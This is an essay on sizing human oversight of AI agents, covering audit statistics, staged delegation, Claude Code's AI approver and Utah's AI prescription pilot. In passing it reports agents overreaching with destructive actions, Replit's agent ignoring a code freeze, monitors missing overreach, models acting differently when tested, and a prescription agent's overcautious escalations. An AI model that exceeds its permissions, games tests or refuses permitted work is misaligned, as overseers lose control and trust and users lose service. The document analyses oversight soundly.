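Suppose a clerk checks 30 claims a week and again catches 60 percent of errors. If a change in the returns policy pushes the agent's error rate to 20 percent, the clerk has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first week. At the usual error rate of 2 percent, the chance is about 30 percent, so the clerk should worry about several errors in a week but not about one. The clerk would find a fault that affects only one claim in 1,000 about once a year. Audit samples therefore work well for common faults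 but not for rare disasters, which need authority limits or approval beforehand.

The sample has to be random, or customers and staff may learn which claims nobody checks. It also has to include refusals, or the retailer will never find the customers its agent wrongly turned away.

### A second AI as approver

A firm can also have another AI system approve or block the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these prompts, so most of the interruptions don't change what the agent does.

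In auto mode, fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading a file. A second model judges the rest before they take effect. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and it doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. A quick check clears most actions, and a slower one examines the rest. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and after repeated blocks a person takes over.

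The approver is still a Claude model, like the agent it checks, so the two may share some blind spots, as the shopkeeper and its chief executive did in Project Vend.

Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them, or about 40. Anthropic also tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, for example by doing something destructive that the user had not asked for. The system let through 17 percent, or about nine.

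The test had only 52 cases, so a few different ones would have changed the result noticeably, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Even so, the test shows that the system stops most actions of this kind and that its misses are not flukes.

Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the system, which may make the result look better than it would on new ones. And the cases come from software work, so they provide little evidence of how well an AI approver would judge refunds.

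How much harm gets through also depends on how often agents overreach, which the test did not measure. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones, and the system would stop about eight. That is a large improvement over letting the agent run without any approval.

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and that it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated approver identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A careful user has a clear advantage here because they know what they meant. If one wrong action could destroy a company's records, a miss rate of about one in six is far too high for the automated approver to be the only protection.

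### Rules for the refund agent

The retailer can now use a set of rules instead of choosing between reviewing every claim and reviewing none. Suppose that 690 of its 1,000 weekly claims are for less than $100, another 300 are for $100 to $563, and ten are for more than $563. A review starts to pay for itself at $563, while the $100 threshold is a matter of judgement.

| Claim | Who decides | Further protection |
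|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | The agent | Limit on total daily payments |
| $100 to $563 | The agent | One-day hold on payment; a clerk checks a random tenth |
| Above $563 | The agent proposes and a clerk approves | The payment system refuses to pay without approval |

A clerk should decide claims above about $1,380 from scratch, because a clerk alone is cheapest there. The retailer doesn't need to regularly check a sample of payments below $100, because the same agent applies the same policy to larger claims, where any misreading of the policy will probably show up.

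To catch customers who keep each false claim small, the retailer should add up each customer's claims over a month, so that five claims for $150 each count as one for $750 and go to a clerk. A clerk should also review refunds of any amount to a card or account that the customer did not use for the purchase, and the few claims that the agent is least sure about.

Refusals need a separate rule, because they spend no money and so a spending limit won't stop them. A clerk could check 20 refusals a week, chosen at random from all amounts, and every refused customer should be able to ask for a person.

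If the escalation rules or the agent flag 40 claims a week as needing a clerk, the clerk would review about 100 claims in total: ten large claims, 30 sampled ones, 20 refusals and the 40 escalations. These reviews would take about eight hours and cost $400, compared with 83 hours and $4,000 for reviewing everything. Most of the agent's 20 or so weekly errors would still go undetected, but on claims this small, those errors cost less than the reviews needed to catch them.

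The payment system has to enforce these limits, because a refund agent could ignore a written instruction, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze. The retailer may want to raise the limits once it has evidence that the agent is reliable, but the agent should not be able to change them.

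## How much evidence shows that an agent is reliable enough?

Before the retailer raises its agent's limits, it needs a track record, meaning the checked results of the agent's past decisions of one kind. A month without a known error is weak evidence of reliability if someone checked only a few decisions or checked them poorly.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets each claim wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n claims in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce the clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

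(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n checked decisions with no error, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

To show an error rate below 0.1 percent, the retailer needs 3,000 decisions without an error. At 1,000 claims a week, that takes three weeks. Large claims, where errors cost the most, arrive at only ten a week, so 3,000 of them take nearly six years. Showing that a $1 million mistake happens less than once in 100,000 claims would take 300,000 claims of all sizes without one, which is also nearly six years.

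Gathering the evidence in three weeks requires somebody to check every claim, which takes 250 hours and costs $12,000. If a clerk checks only 30 random claims a week, gathering the same evidence takes nearly two years. Unchecked claims don't count as evidence, even if they cause few complaints. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that before relying on a report that a drug had no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

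The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If 60 of the 3,000 clean claims came from customers abroad, the record shows only that the error rate on claims from these customers is below about 5 percent.

A good agent can easily fail such a strict test. If its true error rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 claims without a mistake. A firm can allow for a few errors by checking more claims. One error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one error in 4,750 claims would still show a rate below 0.1 percent. Two errors raise the bound to about 6.3/n.

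The agent in the refund example gets 2 percent of claims wrong, so it would almost certainly fail a test for a 0.1 percent error rate, but the retailer may not need a rate that low. By the earlier formula, reviewing a $120 claim is worth the $4 cost only if the error rate is above about 6.3 percent. Two errors in a hundred checked claims are enough to show that the rate is below that. For a $2,000 claim, review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 1.2 percent. Showing that takes about 260 checked claims with no errors, or half a year at ten a week.

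### When the checker misses errors

If reviewers catch only 60 percent of errors and the true error rate is p, they find an error in any given claim with probability 0.6 × p. If they find none in n claims, the rule of three puts 0.6 × p below 3/n, so p is below 5/n. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent, the retailer then needs 5,000 claims with no errors found instead of 3,000, and collecting that many large claims takes almost ten years. If a test with planted errors shows only that the catch rate is between 50 and 70 percent, the cautious choice is to assume 50 percent, which raises the limit on p to 6/n.

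Reviewers can differ widely in how many problems they catch. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated that 30 reviewers of medical cases recognised 65 percent of adverse events (harm caused by treatment) on average, with individual rates from 6 to 93 percent. An average catch rate may therefore be a poor guide to how much a particular clerk will catch.

Reviewers also mark correct decisions as wrong. At the 0.5 percent rate in the refund example, they would flag about 15 of 3,000 correct decisions, so even a perfect agent would almost never have a clean record. A second person can examine each flagged claim. Alternatively, the retailer can correct the overall rate with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives for AI checkers. Rewritten for errors, it is

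true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of false claims and wrongly flag 0.5 percent of correct ones. If they flag 1.69 percent of all claims, the true rate of false claims is (1.69 − 0.5) ÷ (60 − 0.5), or 2 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the bias from such mistakes also affects comparisons in which an AI judge picks the better of two systems.

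The formula is of little use when errors are very rare, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. If the retailer's estimate of the false alarm rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected error rate is off by about 0.17 points, which is more than the 0.1 percent error rate the retailer is trying to measure.

A second copy of the agent's own model is probably a poor checker. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two copies of a small model, working one after the other, on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. The copies failed 39 and 37 percent of the time. Both failed on 36 percent of tasks, compared with the roughly 15 percent expected if their failures had been independent. When at least one copy failed, both did 90 percent of the time. Replacing the second copy with another company's model reduced this only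 to 79 percent. These results suggest that a copy will miss many of the errors the retailer is looking for, but they don't show what share it would catch, because the agents weren't checking each other and stronger models may behave differently.

### Using what the firm already knows

A Bayesian estimate can include what the retailer knew about its agent beforehand, which the rule of three leaves out. The retailer first assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and these probabilities form the prior. It then multiplies each probability by the chance of getting the observed record at that error rate, and rescales the results to add up to one.

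If the retailer starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, 3,000 clean claims give almost the same answer as the rule of three. The retailer can also count claims from earlier tests, but the calculation requires it to state how much weight it gives them, which is a judgement. With 1,000 clean test claims, it needs only 2,000 more clean claims if it gives the tests full weight, or 2,500 if it counts each test claim as half a real one.

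*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that high prior confidence in a self-driving car can reduce the required failure-free driving to a feasible distance. The danger is that a firm that starts out confident needs little evidence to stay confident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a more careful version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 80 percent confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. A vendor's sales figures would justify very little confidence under this approach.

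### Looking at the results every week

The rule of three assumes that the retailer decides in advance how many claims to check. In practice, a manager will check the results every week and give the agent more freedom when they look good. Suppose the manager waits for 3,000 clean claims in a row and starts counting again after every error. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the manager keeps waiting, the agent will eventually pass, on average after about 19,000 claims, or 19 weeks.

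A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the results. The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The retailer starts with an imaginary $1 and, on each claim, bets that the agent is better than the required standard. If the agent is no better than the standard, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. So if the money reaches $20, the retailer has its 95 percent confidence, no matter how often it looked or when it stopped.

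For a required accuracy of 99.9 percent, each claim multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (y − 0.999)

where y is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a correct decision multiplies the money by 1.001. The retailer reaches $20 after about 3,000 correct claims, as with the rule of three, but a single error wipes out almost everything. With λ = 0.5, it needs about 6,000 correct claims, but an error only halves the money, and about 1,400 more correct claims make up the loss. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the average time to a pass ranged from 15 to 404 tasks depending on the size of the bet, while false passes stayed below 5 percent.

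Companies already use tests of this kind to decide whether to release software, and *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts them to deployed agents. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, switching to a Bayesian estimate solves the problem of repeated looks at the data only under specific conditions, despite the common belief that it always does.

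Once the money has reached $20, the agent's pass stands even if the agent later gets worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software kept an agent certified through 340 consecutive failures. The retailer therefore needs a separate alarm to detect a decline.

### When a good record stops being a guide

The rule of three assumes independent errors, but an agent's errors can cluster. An agent that gets every claim wrong in one week out of 50 and none wrong in the rest has a 94 percent chance of making no errors in a given three weeks, even though it handles 3,000 claims in that time. To show that bad weeks come less often than one in 50, the retailer would need about 150 clean weeks, or nearly three years, no matter how many claims the agent handles each week.

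*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that software failures cluster because difficult inputs often arrive together and because one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. Salako and Zhao also find that, when an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. A long clean run could come from a very reliable system or from one that fails in rare, long bursts, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against the bursts.

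Repeating a test does not add new cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent qualifies for a particular job. The method counts several runs of one case as one case and keeps related cases together, such as those from the same customer. Ten runs on each of 300 claims therefore provide 300 cases, not 3,000.

The claims also change. Alenezi distinguishes a change in the mix of cases, such as a rush of returns after Christmas, from a change in the right answer to the same case, as when a company shortens its return period. Dishonest customers change the mix once they learn which false claims the agent accepts, so a record from before then will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

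Success on small claims may not carry over to large ones. A $2,000 claim is more likely to involve several items, a business customer or a practised fraudster. If the retailer calculates a single weekly error rate for all its claims, the agent could get half of the ten large ones wrong and the rate could still look acceptable.

A new model version also weakens the record, because the old results, though still true, describe a different agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies, and lists changes to the model, prompt, tools, memory and surroundings that can make it stop applying. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) concludes that a firm must re-estimate failure rates from new runs after a model update. Epoch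 AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and its successor in November, so a record that takes six years to build would span many versions.

The old record may count for surprisingly little, though throwing all of it away seems too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated without failure in winter and now has to prove itself in summer. In its numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. At that rate, 1,000 clean refunds under an old returns policy would save the retailer less than one day's worth of checked claims. The example keeps the car's software fixed, and the paper leaves updates to future work. After an update, the old record could well count for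 even less, because a model that is better on average may still be worse at some kinds of claim.

When developers fix an error, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recommends keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix has not changed the software's reliability. Suppose the refund agent makes its first mistake after 1,000 clean claims, and the retailer rewrites its instructions. The agent then needs about 3,700 more clean claims to show an error rate below 0.1 percent. It would need only 2,000 more if the retailer deleted the mistake from the record.

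Finally, an agent may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, of OpenAI, write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that existing safety evaluations are generally recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary work. An agent might do the same in a trial where it can see that every refund waits for a clerk. It isn't clear that this matters for routine refunds, but the retailer can easily avoid telling the agent which claims a clerk will check.

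### What to measure besides the error rate

Two agents with the same error rate can need very different supervision. If one gets every gift-card refund wrong and nothing else, the retailer can send those refunds to a clerk, but if the other makes its mistakes at random, the retailer has no such rule for choosing which cases to send.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The first group covers consistency. They run each task five times and score it as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, because both are consistent. An agent that succeeds in three of the five runs scores 0.04. For a retailer, inconsistency means that customers with identical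 claims get different answers. Other measures in this group compare the agent's actions and costs from run to run.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. To measure it, the researchers reword requests, rename or reorder the data the agent reads, and make its tools fail at random. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription". The third group, predictability, covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results and how well that confidence separates its successes from its failures. Both matter for escalation.

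The last group, safety, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm could follow. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent can break a rule and still get the correct result. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent changes a booking for the right customer but skips the identity check because the caller already had the booking reference. A record of outcomes would count this as a success, even though a thief with the same reference would also have been able to change the booking. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

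The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Most models handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when a request was merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is a concern for businesses that want an agent to handle refunds.

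These results come from two sets of tasks, with one set-up for each, and an AI judged the violations. Newer models may do better. The customer service test had only 26 tasks, so an agent that passed them all would have shown only that its error rate was below about 11 percent. Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they become more capable. They agree that a model that is never wrong would be reliable, but argue that current models are far from that, and that two equally accurate models that still make mistakes can fail in very different ways.

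A firm should also record what kind of error the agent made. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can intervene when a car is safe or fail to intervene when it is not. If the records don't distinguish these two failures, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A retailer that records every mistake only as "error" cannot tell 20 wrongly refused customers from 20 payments to fraudsters.

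### Can testing replace a track record?

The retailer can run the agent on 3,000 of its old claims without paying anyone. Six years of archives would also supply the large claims it needs, so it would not have to wait six years for new ones.

The right answers to the old claims are hard to know. If clerks decided 1 percent of them wrongly, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent would disagree with the clerks on about 1.1 percent, so its error rate would appear 11 times as high as it is. A second clerk can determine who was right by examining only the 33 or so disagreements instead of all 3,000 claims. This misses cases where the agent and the first clerk made the same mistake, so the retailer should also recheck a sample of the claims on which they agreed.

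The test should cover both the agent and the rules around it. Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose how confident the agent must be to act without review. They then fix that threshold and test the agent and its rules together on new cases. The system passes only if the lower end of the plausible range meets the target, and any later change to the threshold requires retesting on new cases.

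In a test of 16 AI systems on 750 medical record audits, GPT-5.4 working alone was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent of the time. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6 percent. A firm choosing between them by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more review. A 76 percent target is far too low for paying refunds, and even 750 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is below 0.4 percent.

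Old claims cannot show how a customer would have replied to the agent's questions. Many tests therefore use another AI model as the customer, including the airline test in Rabanser and colleagues' study. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable stand-ins for real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with people on the same tasks and found that they behaved differently. Some differences make the agent's job easier. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test.

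OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) uses real conversations instead. The new model is given the opening of a conversation with an earlier model and writes the next response. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after GPT-5.4's release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. The paper presents the method as an addition to other checks. For a refund agent, it would work best for predicting the next decision, because once the agent acts differently from its predecessor, the rest of the old conversation no longer follows from what the agent did.

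Any test can also miss a failure because it covers far fewer cases than the agent will handle on the job. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a released model often handles vastly more requests than its developers tested. If the refund agent mishandles one claim in 10,000, a test with 3,000 claims has only a 26 percent chance of revealing the fault. The retailer should expect about five such errors in a year of 52,000 claims.

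Testing can therefore rule out a bad agent quickly and shorten the trial of a good one, but it can't show how customers will respond once the agent is making the decisions. For ordinary claims, a few weeks of checked live decisions can show much of this. The retailer can wait longer before trusting the agent with large claims, because a clerk who decides all ten from scratch costs $80 a week, so trusting the agent sooner would save at most about $4,000 a year.

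## How can delegation be widened in stages?

Gradual delegation means reviewing an agent's decisions closely at first and relaxing the review as good results come in. A retailer with a new refund agent, for example, can build a track record for it only by letting it decide claims while someone checks the results. The early reviews stop some bad refunds and also show the retailer how good the agent is, so counting only the bad refunds they stop understates their value.

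Suppose the retailer expects its agent to get 2 percent of claims wrong but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true rate is 15 percent. Reviewing the first 300 claims, worth $120 each, costs $1,200. If the error rate is 2 percent, the reviews prevent only about $255 of losses, a net loss of $945 under the formula for review. But a clerk who catches 60 percent of errors will find about four in those claims if the rate is 2 percent and about 27 if it is 15 percent.

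At a 15 percent error rate, the agent working alone costs $18 a claim, while a clerk costs $9.20. Replacing a bad agent with clerks would therefore save about $8,700 a week on 990 small claims. With a one-in-five chance that the agent is bad, the expected saving is about $1,700 a week, so the trial recovers its cost within a week of ending. A year later, reviewing another 300 claims would cost the same and probably change nothing, because the retailer would already know the error rate.

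For similar reasons, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), argues that trust should match what an agent can actually do, and that oversight should change with the task and with feedback on the agent's performance. They would control irreversible tasks, such as sending an email to an outsider, more tightly than reversible ones, such as drafting it. They think a firm needs less trust to delegate work when the result is easy to verify. So an agent with a good record should get more freedom over work that is easy to check and undo than over work that is neither. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that people will ever choose to trust agents with moral decisions.

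Anthropic similarly says it aims to give its Claude models more autonomy as trust grows. For now, its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts a high priority on not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution concerns the character of a model that millions of people use, so it supports gradual delegation in principle but doesn't set the refund amount above which a retailer should require human approval.

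*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages for businesses. The agent first gives advice, then shares the work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works more freely within recorded and enforced rules. An agent would move up based on demonstrated reliability, but the paper doesn't specify how much is enough. Its example of an agent that answers customers' emails is only an illustration.

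### From shadow mode to audit samples

The retailer could start in shadow mode, where the agent decides each claim but only the clerk's decision takes effect. Clerks are deciding the claims anyway, so this costs little extra. If the agent gets 2 percent of 300 claims wrong and the clerks get 1 percent wrong, they will disagree about nine times, and a second clerk can settle those cases for about $72. The first clerk never sees the agent's answer, so can't be swayed by it. But a customer with a false claim gains nothing from fooling an agent whose decision has no effect, so the retailer learns little about fraud this way.

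In the next stage, the agent proposes a decision on each claim and a clerk approves it. After that, clerks approve only the exceptions, which are claims that the escalation rules or the agent flags, and the agent pays the rest. In the last stage, clerks still handle exceptions but check only a small audit sample of the other claims.

The retailer should set a pass mark for each move up before it sees the results. Reviewing a $120 claim isn't worthwhile if the agent's error rate is below about 6.3 percent. If 300 claims in shadow mode contain no more than 11 errors, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that threshold. An agent that errs 2 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of passing, while one that errs 10 percent of the time has almost no chance. In the later stages, the pass mark falls to five detected errors because a single clerk misses 40 percent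 of errors. A retailer that cares about wrongly refused customers may want a stricter pass mark.

| Stage | What the clerks do | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decide every claim | At most 11 errors in 300 claims | Not applicable |
| Approval of each case | Approve every claim | At most five errors found in 300 claims | More than five errors found in 300 claims |
| Approval of exceptions | Approve flagged claims and check 100 others a week | At most five errors found in 300 checks | More than five errors found in a week |
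| Audit sample | Approve flagged claims and check 30 others a week | Not applicable | Three or more errors found in a week |

The 300 claims in each stage should be spread over about three weeks, because errors can cluster. If the agent fails, somebody should find the cause before it tries again.

Moving an agent down should take less evidence than moving it up, because a needless week of approving every small claim costs about $4,000 in reviews, while a week of leaving alone an agent that errs 20 percent of the time costs about $24,000. Under the rule in the last row, an agent with a 2 percent error rate would trigger a false alarm about once in three and a half years. If its error rate jumped to 20 percent, the alarm would go off in the first week about 72 percent of the time. Acting on two errors instead of three would raise that to 89 percent, but would cause a false alarm about every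 20 weeks.

Some events should reduce the agent's authority regardless of its error count. One payment to the wrong person's bank account is a good reason to bring back approvals, and so is a new model version. Claims of different sizes can be at different stages. For example, the agent may decide $120 refunds with only a sample audited, while clerks still decide every $2,000 refund.

### Authority that lapses with its evidence

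Shajari goes further and proposes that an agent should hold authority only while current evidence justifies it. The owner sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Software then works out how much the agent may do now within that limit, based on the firm's risk policy and the evidence that still applies. If some of the evidence stops applying, the agent's authority shrinks, and it can grow back when new evidence comes in.

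The paper's main example is a trading agent that passed its tests in a calm market. When the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer show that the agent is safe, even though the agent has not changed. The software could lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each trade, or allow the agent only to make recommendations.

An agent's authority may also change while one of its decisions is waiting to take effect. Shajari describes an order placed under version 41 of an agent's authority. While the order is queued, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. The gateway to the broker then rejects the order because it carries the old version number, and the order must be authorised again. The retailer has the same problem with refunds held for a day. If a clerk discovers at noon that the agent is misreading the returns policy, the refunds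 it approved that morning should also wait for a clerk.

This only works if somebody has recorded what the evidence depends on. If the retailer never noted that its 300 test claims all came from domestic customers, the agent will keep its full authority when the retailer starts selling abroad. Shajari tested the software only in simulated trading, so the results show that it can follow its rules, but not whether it would save a real firm money.

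### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI agent made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a decision with much more at stake than a refund. The state can waive some of its rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

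The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes how an AI agent renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription on an electronic prescribing network, and the agent then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The agent approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days if everything looks routine, and escalates to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

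The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the agent's renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Other accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. A state spokesperson said that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement specifies 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. The permitted drugs fall into nine classes, so 250 prescriptions in each would have meant 2,250 reviews and a much better test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every decision for the next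 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the actual reviews could still differ from it.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, the first or second physician agreed with 97 percent of the agent's renewal recommendations.

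The agent escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians thought 31 percent of those escalations were overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, then, the agent recommended about 72 renewals, including about two that neither physician approved. It also escalated about nine requests that it could have renewed.

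The 97 percent figure is biased in the agent's favor. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved renewals would probably have produced some objections too. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging a recommendation the agent had already made, which may have swayed them.

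However, the second physician approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals, so some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors. *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other and that an outside evaluation has begun.

Doctronic had earlier reported a much higher figure. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of visits but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. It was weak evidence of how often physicians would agree with the AI's prescription renewals, because urgent care is a different job.

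The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that it had heard about the pilot only after the launch, and argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement because a patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects.

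The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot already met the usual standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the worry about phase one but not about the later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to any plan that lets an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time, partly because a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

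About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits because it had postponed most of those measurements to the later phases.

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The state has since removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements for patient records and set up a working group with the medical board. The agreement was for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

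### Can Utah's phases detect a bad agent?

If physicians found no bad renewals among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the error rate. An agent at that limit would make about 120 bad renewals in 10,000. Another 1,000 patients with no bad renewals would lower the limit to about 0.24 percent.

The pilot's record isn't perfect, however. If the agent recommended 180 renewals for the first 250 patients and neither physician approved five of them, the true rate of questionable renewals could be as high as 6 percent. Most of these renewals would probably do no harm. The physicians had asked for more information, and Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the disagreements it analysed for the state in the first three months.

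The test provides even less evidence about any particular drug. With 192 drugs on the list, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and renewing a blood thinner is riskier than renewing an allergy tablet. A physician could review the first few dozen renewals of each risky drug, regardless of how many patients have already been treated in the pilot.

The agreement also sets no pass mark for the measures it requires from Doctronic, such as how often physicians agree with the agent. The state requires "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves room for sensible judgement but also for pressure to accept a disappointing result. Because physicians disagree with one another, requiring perfect agreement would be unfair. It would be better to have two physicians decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer, and to require the agent to agree with them about as often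 as they agree with each other.

Doctronic may also adjust the agent between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals because many escalations were overly cautious. This would help patients who now have to wait for a physician. But the good results came from a cautious agent, so a less cautious one would need a new test, at least on the cases the old one would have escalated. The state's AI office said in its data sheet, according to TechTarget, that it was in no hurry to reduce the agent's caution.

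Phase two is a sensible intermediate step. If a physician finds a bad renewal soon after the agent issues it, someone can call the patient before they have taken much of a 90-day supply. But phase three removes most of this protection. If the agent made ten bad renewals in a month, a 10 percent audit would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time, even if the physicians caught every error in the renewals they reviewed. A 5 percent audit would miss all ten about 60 percent of the time.

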